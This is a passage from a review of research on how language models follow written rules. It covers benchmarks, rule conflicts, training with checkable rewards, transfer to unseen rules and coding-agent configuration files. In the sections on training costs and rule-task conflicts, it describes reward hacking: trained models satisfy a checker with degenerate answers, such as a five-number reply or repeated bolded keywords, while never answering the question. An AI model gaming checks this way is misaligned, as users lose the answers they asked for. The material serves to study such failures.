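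The researchers attribute much of the difference between models to thinking, which lets a model plan an answer, then check and correct a draft. In English, thinking helped Qwen3-235B greatly with typos, formatting and deliberate errors, but not with code comments, trick puzzles or flawed questions. In Chinese, the Thinking version did better on every type except question correction. Some of the English gains may have come from having space to count typos or keep track of which answers should be wrong. If they came mainly from suppressing habits, it is unclear why thinking didn't also help with a ban on code comments.

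One of Claude 4 Opus's errors shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a failure. The prompt asked for three sentences about traffic lights with one, two and three typos, respectively. The third sentence had four misspellings ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"), so the model had clearly departed from its habit of correct spelling but miscounted. The second sentence, as printed in the paper, had none, which could be a return to the habit or another counting mistake.

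When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best one, four of the five models scored close to or above 90. This suggests that the models could answer most of the questions correctly, but not that they were close to doing so reliably. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time (1 − 0.93³²). Keeping the best answer can also inflate the score through the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of bad answers at random, it would pass at least one of 32 bad answers 48% of the time.

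*Inverse IFEval* infers a model's habits from the conventions of post-training. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured many of them directly. Their benchmark tests coding agents, models that edit files and run commands, with rules drawn from the kinds of instructions software projects give them. To find out what agents do by default, the researchers ran nine models on tasks with the rule under test left out. Of the 642 rules in their library, 115 match the default, 282 oppose it and 245 are neutral. A rule was labelled from these runs if at least five of the nine models agreed, and many of the other labels came from the researchers' earlier judgements.

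They then ran 12 models three times on 60 coding tasks that used some of these rules. The models obeyed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules overall, but 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed the default. Every model did worse on the opposing rules, by 5.8 points on average.

This understates the effect of habits, because the overall figure already includes the opposing rules, which account for 51.7% of the verdicts. Huang and colleagues do not report matching and neutral rules separately, but it is possible to estimate a combined rate for the two groups:

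overall = s × opposing + (1 − s) × rest

77.8% ≈ 0.517 × 72.0% + 0.483 × rest, so rest ≈ 84%

Here s is the share of verdicts that concern opposing rules. The models therefore obeyed about 72% of opposing rules and about 84% of the others, a difference of 12 points. This difference varied considerably between models.

| Model | All rules | Opposing rules | Matching and neutral rules (estimated) |
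|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 90% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 83% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 82% |

These results show that defaults matter, but they are also fairly good evidence that models follow the content of rules. A model that ignored its instructions would rarely satisfy a rule that opposed its own default, and these models did so most of the time. However, the "opposing" label was based on five of nine models, so some of the 12 models may have satisfied certain "opposing" rules by default. The 72% is therefore an adherence rate, not a precise measure of how much the rules changed the models' behavior.

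The opposing rules may also have been harder in other ways, which would account for part of the difference. About 87% of the verdicts involved GPT-5.2 as a judge. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a small sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of 116 comparable verdicts. But the difference between overall and opposing scores does not depend on the judge. It was larger, at 13.1 points, among the 5,013 verdicts that programs produced without a judge, although those verdicts covered a different mix of rules.

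The agents broke rules that required an action or set a minimum slightly more often (23.8%) than rules that banned an action or set a maximum (20.8%). An agent's habit of leaving something out can make it break a rule as easily as a habit of adding something.

### Many rules at once

A model that obeys a rule given alone may break it when it is one of 200. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that tests this by asking for a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. Each rule is to include a particular word, so longer lists don't introduce harder kinds of rule. When the list reached 500 words, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them.

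Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarises how models' accuracy fell as the number of rules grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of rules and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early. At around 150 to 200 rules, models broke rules near the end of the list noticeably more often than rules near the start. In far longer lists, the errors were more evenly spread. Since all the rules required the same operation, the position effect suggests that the rules competed with one another, not that some were too hard for the models.

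The 2025 scores are now largely out of date. The software company Arize reran the test on newer models in 2026, and its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a roughly tenfold improvement in a year. This is a company blog post, though, and including a listed word is one of the easiest rules to follow. Having every required word in the prompt may by itself make a model more likely to use them, and some of the words would probably appear in a business report anyway.

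Kutomanov designed a test that avoids these problems. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. There is no sensible task to distract it and no natural continuation to favour. Each rule is a simple substitution that does not interact with the others, and a program can check every place where a rule applies. The result is a capacity:

C(q) = the number of rules at which the chance of a correct replacement falls to q

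For GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, C(0.95) was about 37 to 38 rules, based on more than 640,000 replacements. It fell to about 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. So more rules, and more places to apply them, were enough to cause errors even when the model had nothing else to do.

Some other studies count a response as a success only if it obeys every rule, which makes the decline look steeper. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules and varied their format and position. According to Kutomanov's summary, once a prompt had 80 rules, almost every response from all five models broke at least one, regardless of format or position. *AGENTIF* (2025), which uses instructions from real agent applications, similarly found that hardly any response met every requirement when the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. A model can score near zero on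 this measure and still follow most of its instructions. If it obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, it would obey all of them in less than 2% of its responses.

The choice of checker can also change the result. Kutomanov describes an experiment from *When Instructions Multiply* in which a language model judged that 65.7% of responses obeyed all ten of their rules, while a program found that only 21.3% did. Vasileva (2026) uses only programs to check responses in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, and describes the decline in compliance as a phase transition, an abrupt change once the number of rules passes a certain point.

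Adding rules does not always reduce compliance. In LIFT-Bench, rules attached to other sections of a document barely affected the strongest models. Compliance seems to depend more on how many rules apply to the same text and how easily they can be satisfied together. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) built prompts with up to ten rules and scored how much the rules conflicted. They found that conflict was an important reason why compliance fell as the number of rules grew. Conflict becomes more likely with more rules because any pair might conflict, and ten rules form 45 pairs.

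### Conflicts between rules

When two rules contradict each other, the model has to break at least one, so a test can show which rule it obeys and whether the prompt determined the choice. Developers usually intend instructions in the system prompt to take priority over a user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models follow this priority when given conflicting rules, including simple ones about formatting. None did so reliably. Instead, the models strongly favoured certain types of rule, whichever one was supposed to take priority.

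Researchers can see this kind of bias more easily if they swap the two rules. Suppose the system prompt requires upper case, the user requires lower case, and the model writes in lower case. The model might be giving priority to the user's rule, or it might be biased toward lower case. If it still writes in lower case after the swap, bias is the better explanation. If it switches to upper case, the source of the rule probably determined which one it followed.

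Huang and colleagues used such swaps in a separate experiment on nine models, placing four pairs of conflicting style rules in different parts of a coding agent's instructions. When the rules conflicted, the models followed those in the system prompt, the project's own files and the user's message about equally often. They usually followed any of these over rules in the description of a tool, which they usually followed over rules in the description of a skill (a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of job). This order is a general tendency, since only six of the nine models individually showed it exactly.

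When a rule in a skill description conflicted with another rule, agents usually followed the other one. In the main benchmark, however, they obeyed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions. The rules were not matched between the two experiments, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they illustrate that a model can follow a kind of rule when nothing contradicts it and break it when another rule does.

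### Conflicts between a rule and the task

A rule can also conflict with its task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. A useful recipe has to mention the mascarpone more than once, and it is hard to write more than a few sentences without repeating "the" or "and". A model that writes a normal recipe fails the check, but its answer is more useful to the reader than a list of unrelated words. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models prioritize the task, while models with constraint training tend to prioritize the rule.

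GPT-4.1 rated responses against the original request with the rule removed. The Tülu model's responses scored lower after training, even though it obeyed more rules. In an extreme case, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, and certain words such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never answered the question.

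As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second signal from a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is in general. The combined reward was:

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

V is the reward for obeying the rules, and S is the reward model's score, which averaged about 7. A response that obeys the rules therefore earns extra reward only if it is also a reasonably good answer. The next table compares the results, using AlpacaEval 2 to measure general answer quality.

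| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for rules only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for rules and answer quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

With the combined reward, answer quality almost recovered, but the gain on IFBench shrank from about 19 points to less than five. This may be partly because the model trained for only 1,100 steps. Even so, the results suggest that much of the original gain came from training the model to put the rule ahead of answer quality, and less of it from improving its ability to satisfy both. Some of the Tülu model's early failures on word rules may therefore have occurred because post-training had taught it to put clear writing ahead of the rule, even though it might have been able to write a stilted paragraph whose words began with successive letters of the alphabet.

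Adding a rule can also reduce performance on the task itself. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal (2026), who combined IFEval's formatting rules with tasks of increasing difficulty. Compliance with the rules fell by 2% to 21%, but for one model, a formatting rule reduced accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can produce the same failure, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart. The following table shows what to expect if only one cause is present.

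| Test | The operation is too hard | A habit wins | Rules compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the rule alone, with an easy task | still fails | still fails | succeeds |
| Replace it with an equally hard rule that suits the habit | still fails | succeeds | may still fail |
| Repeat the rule at the end of the prompt | little change | may improve | often improves |
| Ask the model to check finished texts against the rule | may make mistakes | usually correct | usually correct |

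The simplest way to test why a model breaks a rule is to try the rule on an easy task. If a model cannot write a sentence of exactly 12 words when that is the only instruction, we don't need the other rules to explain why it also fails in a long report. *When Instructions Multiply* similarly measured GPT-4o's success on each rule alone before testing several together.

Repeating a rule helps identify when a model has lost track of it. In Mittal's experiments, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Kutomanov describes a 2024 benchmark, MMMT-IF, in which rules accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Restating them all at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. A model does not learn to count or spell from a reminder, so failures that a reminder fixes cannot have been due to a lack of ability.

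Letting the model correct its response has a similar use. Elder and colleagues found that a correction step after the first response raised compliance by up to seven points for prompts with two rules and up to four points for prompts with ten. Where compliance improved, the model was able to follow rules it had broken in its first attempt. But the gains were modest, which suggests that many failures had causes that a second pass could not easily fix.

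Asking a model to check texts shows whether it can recognise text that follows a rule even when it fails to write such text itself. If a model writes a paragraph that breaks the alphabet rule, researchers could start a new conversation, show it a mixture of paragraphs that obey and break the rule, and ask it to identify the violations. They would need about equal numbers of each, because if most of the paragraphs complied, a model that approved everything would look accurate. If the model reliably identifies the violations, it understands what the rule requires but has trouble writing text that complies. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the rule, or it may have understood the rule but lacked access to the letters in the words, which it needs for both checking and writing.

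To test for a habit, researchers can compare a rule with its opposite. A model that comments its code both when told to and when told not to may be acting on habit in both cases. The comparison is fair only if the two rules are about equally difficult, and a ban can be harder to follow because naming the forbidden thing can prompt the model to produce it. To see how strong the habit is, researchers can run the same task without either rule, as Huang and colleagues did.

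Even when the cause of a failure is known, a pass-or-fail score can hide the effect of a rule's content. Suppose a model writes 108 words when told to write exactly 100, and 213 when told to write exactly 200. It fails both times, so adherence is 0% and the rule's incremental effect on the pass rate cannot be above zero. But the output nearly doubles when the number in the rule doubles, which is good evidence that the model uses the number. Measuring the distance from the target would reveal this effect, and counting the share of words that correctly ended in "b" would do the same for the Grand Canal example.

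Failures of this kind are therefore not evidence against content-driven following, and neither is breaking one of two incompatible rules. Failures caused by habit are more mixed evidence. If a model obeys an against-prior rule 40% of the time and never produces the required behavior without the rule, the instruction clearly has an effect but does not reliably control the output. The same is true of a rule that works alone but fails among 200 others.

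A failure is the strongest evidence against a model following what an instruction says when the model could easily obey the rule, nothing else in the prompt competes with the rule, and the output is the same as it would have been without it. The smallest Qwen3.5 model in Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment came close to meeting these conditions when it was instructed to give wrong answers. It could usually identify the right answer, so it could have obeyed by choosing any other option, but the instruction hardly changed how often it was wrong.

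## Training on some rules and testing on others

Constraint training made Tülu 3 8B much better at following kinds of rules it had never practised, including rules about the letters in words. Such training may therefore teach a model to read a rule and follow it, or it may only give the model a larger stock of responses, some of which happen to suit the new rules. To distinguish these explanations, researchers train a model on some rules and test it on held-out rules, which are types they excluded from training.

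### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Pyatkin and colleagues call their version for instructions IF-RLVR. It repeats four steps:

1. Take an ordinary request and add one or more rules that a program can check.
2. Have the model write several answers to it (16 in this case).
3. Run the checkers and reward each answer for the rules it obeys.
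4. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

When a prompt has n rules, the reward for an answer is a sum:

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here v is the reward for passing the check on one rule, and the multiplier m and weight w can make some rules count for more. If v, m and w are all 1, an answer that obeys two of three rules earns 2.

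The fourth step compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a prompt has one rule and four of the 16 answers pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

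An answer that passes by accident gets the same reward as one that passes because the model used the rule. Varying the rules reduces the reward a model can get by accident. If one prompt requires lower case and the next requires upper case, a model that always writes in the same case will fail one of them.

### Results on held-out rules

Pyatkin and colleagues call their 29 new training rules IFTrain. They used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most of their experiments and kept IFBench's rules for testing.

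The trained Tülu model's IFBench score is 45.9 in the text of their paper but 44.6 in its tables. The gain reported in the text is also measured from the finished Tülu 3, whereas the training began from an earlier version. The following comparison uses the tables' figures and adds two other post-trained models. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Fall in failures, IFEval | Fall in failures, IFBench |
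|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 | 57% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 | 33% | 33% |

All three models gained at least as many points on the held-out rules (IFBench) as on the practised ones (IFEval), but they had more room to improve on IFBench. Training removed more than half of the Tülu and Qwen models' failures on IFEval but only about a quarter of their failures on IFBench. It removed the same share of OLMo 2's failures on both. Some of the improvement clearly carried over to rules outside the training set, though for two of the models much of it did not.

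It is less clear how new the held-out rules were. The same researchers wrote both sets, and they designed IFTrain to cover basic skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying from the prompt. IFBench also tests these skills, so a rule that is new to a model might still require an operation it practised in training. For this reason, Goldstein and colleagues treat IFBench as close to IFTrain and look for transfer in benchmarks that differ more.

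### What the training rules contributed

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data and found that putting more rules in each prompt helped. Models trained with up to five or six rules at once did better than those trained with up to three, even though neither benchmark puts more than three rules in a prompt. On IFBench, the best result also came from training with more than one rule per prompt.

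They also trained models on all 29 IFTrain rules plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 IFEval rules. Training on all 25 IFEval rules gave the best score on IFEval, but the number of IFEval rules had less effect on IFBench scores.

Another experiment kept the rules but changed their numbers. For "at most N sentences", for example, the training prompts used values of N between 20 and 40, and the test prompts used values between 1 and 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

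The lower score could be evidence of drilling, since a model that had fully learned what "at most N sentences" means should be able to apply it to any N. But the model may also have hardly trained on the rule, because a limit of 20 to 40 sentences is easy to meet by default. If nearly all 16 answers are shorter than that, they all earn the same reward and the model isn't trained to shorten its answers.

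Pyatkin and colleagues also left out one category of IFEval rules at a time from training. Omitting length or keyword rules lowered the IFEval score most, while omitting rules about format or upper and lower case barely changed it. The model already obeyed nearly all the format rules before the training, so this result doesn't show that it learned them from practising other kinds. The score on the omitted category alone would be more informative than the overall score, which mostly reflects rules that the model did practise.

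A final experiment compared RLVR with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods started from the same Tülu model and used the same prompts and checkers. On the practised rules in IFEval, RLVR scored 89.7 and DPO 79.7. This advantage almost disappeared on the held-out rules in IFBench, where RLVR scored 30.6 and DPO 29.3, a difference of about four prompts out of 300. RLVR's IFBench score was also far below the final model's 44.6, so the amount of transfer can vary greatly between training runs.

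### Training on rules that need a judge

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, trained models on a wider range of rules. Their 22,000 prompts contain 6.2 rules each on average, of five types: length, keywords, format, content and style. Programs check the first three types, and a reasoning model judges the other two. The reward is an average:

R = (H + S) ÷ 2

H is 1 if the answer obeys every rule that a program checks, and S is 1 if the judge decides it obeys all the others. Unlike the sum Pyatkin and colleagues used, this scoring gives no credit for obeying only some of the rules in a group.

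The training raised the IFEval score of an early version of Tülu 3, which had learned only from example answers, from 68.4% to 84.5%. Scores rose in most of IFEval's categories, including some outside the five training types, though the gains were larger for the types it was trained on. The training data was in English and had only one request per conversation, but the model also improved on multi-turn conversations in several languages, where its third-turn score rose from 40.3% to 54.0%.

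Peng and colleagues also tried rewarding only one kind of rule. With rewards only for rules that a program could check, the model reached 74.7% on IFEval. With rewards only for rules about content and style, which needed a judge, it reached 76.2%, a gain of almost eight points. IFEval consists entirely of checkable rules, so this gain suggests that the model had learned more than how to satisfy particular checkers.

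This result is hard to explain by drilling alone, but it doesn't prove that the model learned a general skill. About 78% of the rules in the data needed a judge, so the model got more practice with these than with other rules. The model also started with little post-training, and other kinds of training might have improved it too. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with no rules about the output. Its average success rate still rose by 6.5 percentage points on IFEval and 3.2 on IFBench. Gains of a few points on held-out rules may therefore have little to do with learning about rules, at least in models with little or no post-training.

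*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports broader transfer from much less data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks with scoring criteria written by experts. The share of criteria the model met on held-out tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by a Qwen model roughly 60 times larger without this training. It also improved on two benchmarks by other researchers. On a test of whether a model keeps to an earlier instruction later in a conversation, its pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. The model also followed system prompts better, possibly because, as the paper notes, they resemble the dense sets of rules in the training data.

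### What the training costs

IF-RLVR lowered the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well a model answers open-ended requests, by about 12 points. It lowered the model's scores in school arithmetic and general knowledge by only one or two points.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the training with Tülu 3 8B and with two small Qwen3 models, each trained with and without thinking. Across these five settings, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the original model had already obeyed the rules, so the rules did not require worse answers in those cases.

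Larger models can show the same problem. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and added a rule to include exactly five numbers. Its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but received a quality score of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for its answer without the rule. The model had used the content of the rule but mostly ignored the question.

To reduce this effect, Yoon and colleagues changed the reward. An ideal answer y to a request x with a rule c should maximise the sum of two terms:

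log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the answer obeys the rule, and the second is high when the answer would be likely given the request alone. IF-RLVR rewards only the first. Simply adding a reward for likelihood made one model repeat itself, because repeated phrases are highly predictable. Yoon and colleagues therefore set two limits for each prompt: the likelihoods of the original model's answers with and without the rule. A new answer that obeys at least one rule earns a bonus if its likelihood falls between these limits and nothing if its likelihood exceeds the upper one.

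This method, called CALIF, raised the average IFBench score to 34.6 and kept answer quality at 4.59. The gain of about eight points was less than half the gain from IF-RLVR. Protecting answer quality removed much of the improvement on held-out rules, as it did with the reward model that Pyatkin and colleagues added.

Rule training can also interfere with other skills. Wei and colleagues found that after IF-RLVR, models more often began a mathematics answer with the result instead of a derivation, and solved fewer competition problems when given up to 32 attempts. They ran each training setup only once, so it is unclear how much these results would vary between runs.

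### General skill or more drilled rules

Studies that test models on a different kind of rule from those they were trained on find much less transfer. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on LIFT-Train, a set of document-writing tasks from the same generator as LIFT-Bench. The table gives scores out of 100. The instructions in AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are richer than those in IFBench, and many need a judge to score the responses.

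| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set produced its largest gain on the benchmark most like it. One model improved by 40 points on LIFT-Bench but by less than one on IFBench, which suggests that it had not learned to read rules in general. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern with IF-RLVR. It beat the original models in only 14 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks of richer instructions, and six of those 14 came from a single setting, Qwen3-4B with thinking. On ComplexBench, the Tülu model improved on format rules, the kind most like its training, but got worse on the other three kinds. CALIF beat the original models in 40 of the 45 comparisons,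 so at least some of IF-RLVR's poor results in these comparisons were due to neglected requests rather than a lack of transfer.

A model may also do better on untrained rules because training has shortened its answers, without having learned to read rules or drilled each one. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. An 18-word answer satisfies most upper limits and avoids most banned words. *SciIF* (2026) describes a milder version of this change. It trained Qwen3-8B on rules for scientific answers and examined 48 IFEval prompts that the model failed before the training and passed after it. Part of the improvement came from leaving out introductions and comments about the answer, which break strict format rules.

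Testing the model with and without a rule, both before and after training, would show how much of the gain comes from plainer answers. If the trained model passes more often than the original even when it isn't given the rule, part of the gain comes from a change in how it answers by default.

To show whether a model is following the rule in its prompt or repeating what it practised in training, a test needs a rule for which the two produce different outputs. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The prompt gave the jack, queen and king a value of 10 each during training, and values of 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, lowered it to 3.4%. The paper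 concludes that reinforcement learning leads models to generalise, while supervised fine-tuning leads them to memorise.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the data instead. They used supervised training to teach models Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt required the numbers 1 to 4 instead, success fell almost to zero. Lin and colleagues then kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old rule, and the models did nearly as well as in training. The models could still solve the puzzle, but they were following the rule from training rather than the one in the prompt.

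Next, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in every training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. The models became much better at following new commands, and their success under the old rule collapsed. The models could ignore the definitions in the prompt when the commands never changed, but had to read them to answer reliably once the commands varied. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where supervised training generalises to methods that are common enough in the training data. This may also be why wider number ranges and more varied rules helped Pyatkin and colleagues' models.

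The same design would work for rules about output. Researchers could train a model on a rule such as "two statements for every question", then reverse it to "two questions for every statement" and score each answer by both versions. A model that follows the rule as written should pass the new check and fail the old one, while a model that only learned the trained pattern should do the opposite. To test whether the skill is general, researchers would also need held-out rules that share no operation with the training rules. If training improved performance on those as much as on closely related rules of equal difficulty, without changing the model's default answers, a general skill would be the best explanation. If the gains shrank steadily as the rules became less similar to the training rules, the model would have learned a set of operations rather than a general ability to follow rules.

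The existing results are closer to the second pattern. Models improve on many rules they never practised, so they are not simply memorising individual rules, but they improve most on rules that resemble their training. They probably had some of the ability already. Peng and colleagues found that, before any rule training, their models were over 20 points more likely to satisfy an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt. Training may partly make existing abilities more reliable.

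### Why published rules wear out

A pass on a new rule is evidence of reading only if a model that merely knew drilled rules would probably have failed. The strength of this evidence is a ratio:

strength = Pr(pass | the model reads new rules) ÷ Pr(pass | the model knows only drilled rules)

Suppose a model that reads new rules passes 80% of the time, and a drilled model passes 10% of the time by accident. The model that reads the rules is then eight times as likely to pass. If developers later train on the rule and both kinds of model pass 90% of the time, a pass no longer helps to tell them apart. The benchmark still measures how reliably a model obeys those rules, which may be all a customer needs to know.

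Developers are likely to train models on a published test's rules, because the checker that scores the test can also supply rewards for training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a public Nvidia dataset of 56,339 training prompts whose rules all come from IFEval's 25 types. IFBench's rules and checkers are public too, and developers have a reason to train on them, since Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, measures instruction following by IFBench scores alone. New training prompts are also easy to make. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with a pool of single rules written by hand, then uses a larger model to turn them into prompts with two to six rules and write a checker for each rule.

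Training a model on operations similar to a benchmark's rules raises its score and weakens the benchmark as a test, even if developers do not copy the rules themselves. Generating new prompts from a published set of rule types does little to prevent this. The LIFT-Bench tasks were on topics that did not appear in LIFT-Train, yet training on LIFT-Train nearly doubled the model's score. To test whether a model can read an unfamiliar rule, researchers need new types of rule that they have kept private or invented after the model's training ended.

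## Experiments that separate a rule's content from its presence

To check that a model complies because of what a rule says, and not because of its prior or priming, researchers rerun the task without the rule, or replace the rule with a bare mention of its words, neutral text or an unrelated rule. If the model complies only when the real rule is present, the rule's content is the likely cause.

### Irrelevant templates in 2021

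An early experiment of this kind seemed to show that an instruction's content hardly mattered. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested language models on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates for turning a pair of sentences into a prompt.

| Kind of template | Text added to the pair |
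|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" the second sentence is true? |
| Moderately misleading | a question about whether one sentence paraphrases the other |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | nothing |

They trained most of the models on between 4 and 256 examples with correct answers, using one template at a time, and then tested them on new pairs. GPT-3 received its examples in the prompt instead. Every model learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates had no consistent effect, although each model did significantly worse with at least one of the two misleading kinds than with instructive templates. Models did much worse overall with null templates.

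These results are weaker evidence against instruction following than they may seem, because the examples came with correct answers, and a model could learn the task from them and ignore the template. A person who saw 32 solved pairs, each with an odd remark about fish stock in the middle, would probably work out the task too.

A better test provides no examples, so that the template is the only description of the task. Most of the models then did barely better than chance. The exceptions were the T0 models, which had been instruction-tuned (an early form of post-training) on hundreds of written prompts. A high score with a misleading template is a bad sign here, because a model that followed an instruction to identify sports news would do badly at entailment. The T0 model with 3 billion parameters did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. Only T0++, which was trained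 on more datasets, scored significantly differently with every kind of template, and Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with the misleading ones. After 16 examples, though, it did about as well with the extremely misleading templates as with the instructive ones.

Newer instruction-tuned models can be far more sensitive to what a prompt asks for. Farajidizaji and Raina found this with the largest Qwen3.5 model when they told it to give wrong answers.

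In the 2021 design, a model can also do well at entailment without the instruction, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether it used the instruction.

### Leaving the rule out

Developers who use coding agents often keep standing rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, added a rule to such files that required the agent to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The comment has no effect when the code runs. The file presented the comment as useful for an internal code-audit system, but an agent would have no reason to write it without the rule.

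After each session, a program extracted the new and changed functions and checked whether each one started with exactly this comment. The table compares sessions without a file to sessions with a 250-line file that had the rule at the top.

| Model and codebase | Functions with the comment, no file | Functions with the comment, with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, starter project for web applications | 0 of 524 | 67.7% of 529 |
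| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Umami (a larger web analytics application) | 0 of 338 | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, starter project | 0 of 544 | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, starter project | 0 of 263 | 82.0% |

Because the baseline is zero, adherence equals the incremental effect. Functions from the same session are not independent, but the baseline is also zero when counted by session. The agents wrote code in 178 sessions without the file and never used the comment. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials), the true baseline rate is probably below 1.7% of sessions.

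The Opus 4.7 figure is not comparable with the others. That model needed a newer version of Claude Code, which turns thinking on by default. The model also asked a question instead of writing code in 18 of 100 sessions with a file.

The sessions without the rule also lacked the other 249 lines of the file. This hardly weakens the result, since unrelated project notes are unlikely to produce this particular comment. A more serious gap is that no version of the file mentioned the comment without requiring it, so merely seeing the comment mentioned could account for part of the 67.7%.

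Comparisons of real projects before and after a rule change are much harder to interpret. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) assessed 160 rule changes in open-source projects. On average, the projects' files complied with the rules 49% of the time before the change and 72% afterwards. But developers may write down a rule while reorganising their code to fit it, so the rise does not show how much the rule changed the output of their coding tools.

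### How adherence changed within a session

McMillan also found that agents left out the comment more often as they wrote more functions. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so the finding needs replication. On average, each further function had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

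For example, an agent with an 80% chance of complying has odds of 4 to 1. Ten functions later, its odds are 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 to 1, or a chance of about 69%.

This average covers tasks with very different results. The figures below are for Sonnet 4.6 on the three tasks that involved many functions, with all versions of the file combined.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment | Change in odds per function |
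|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | none detected |
| Restructure an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

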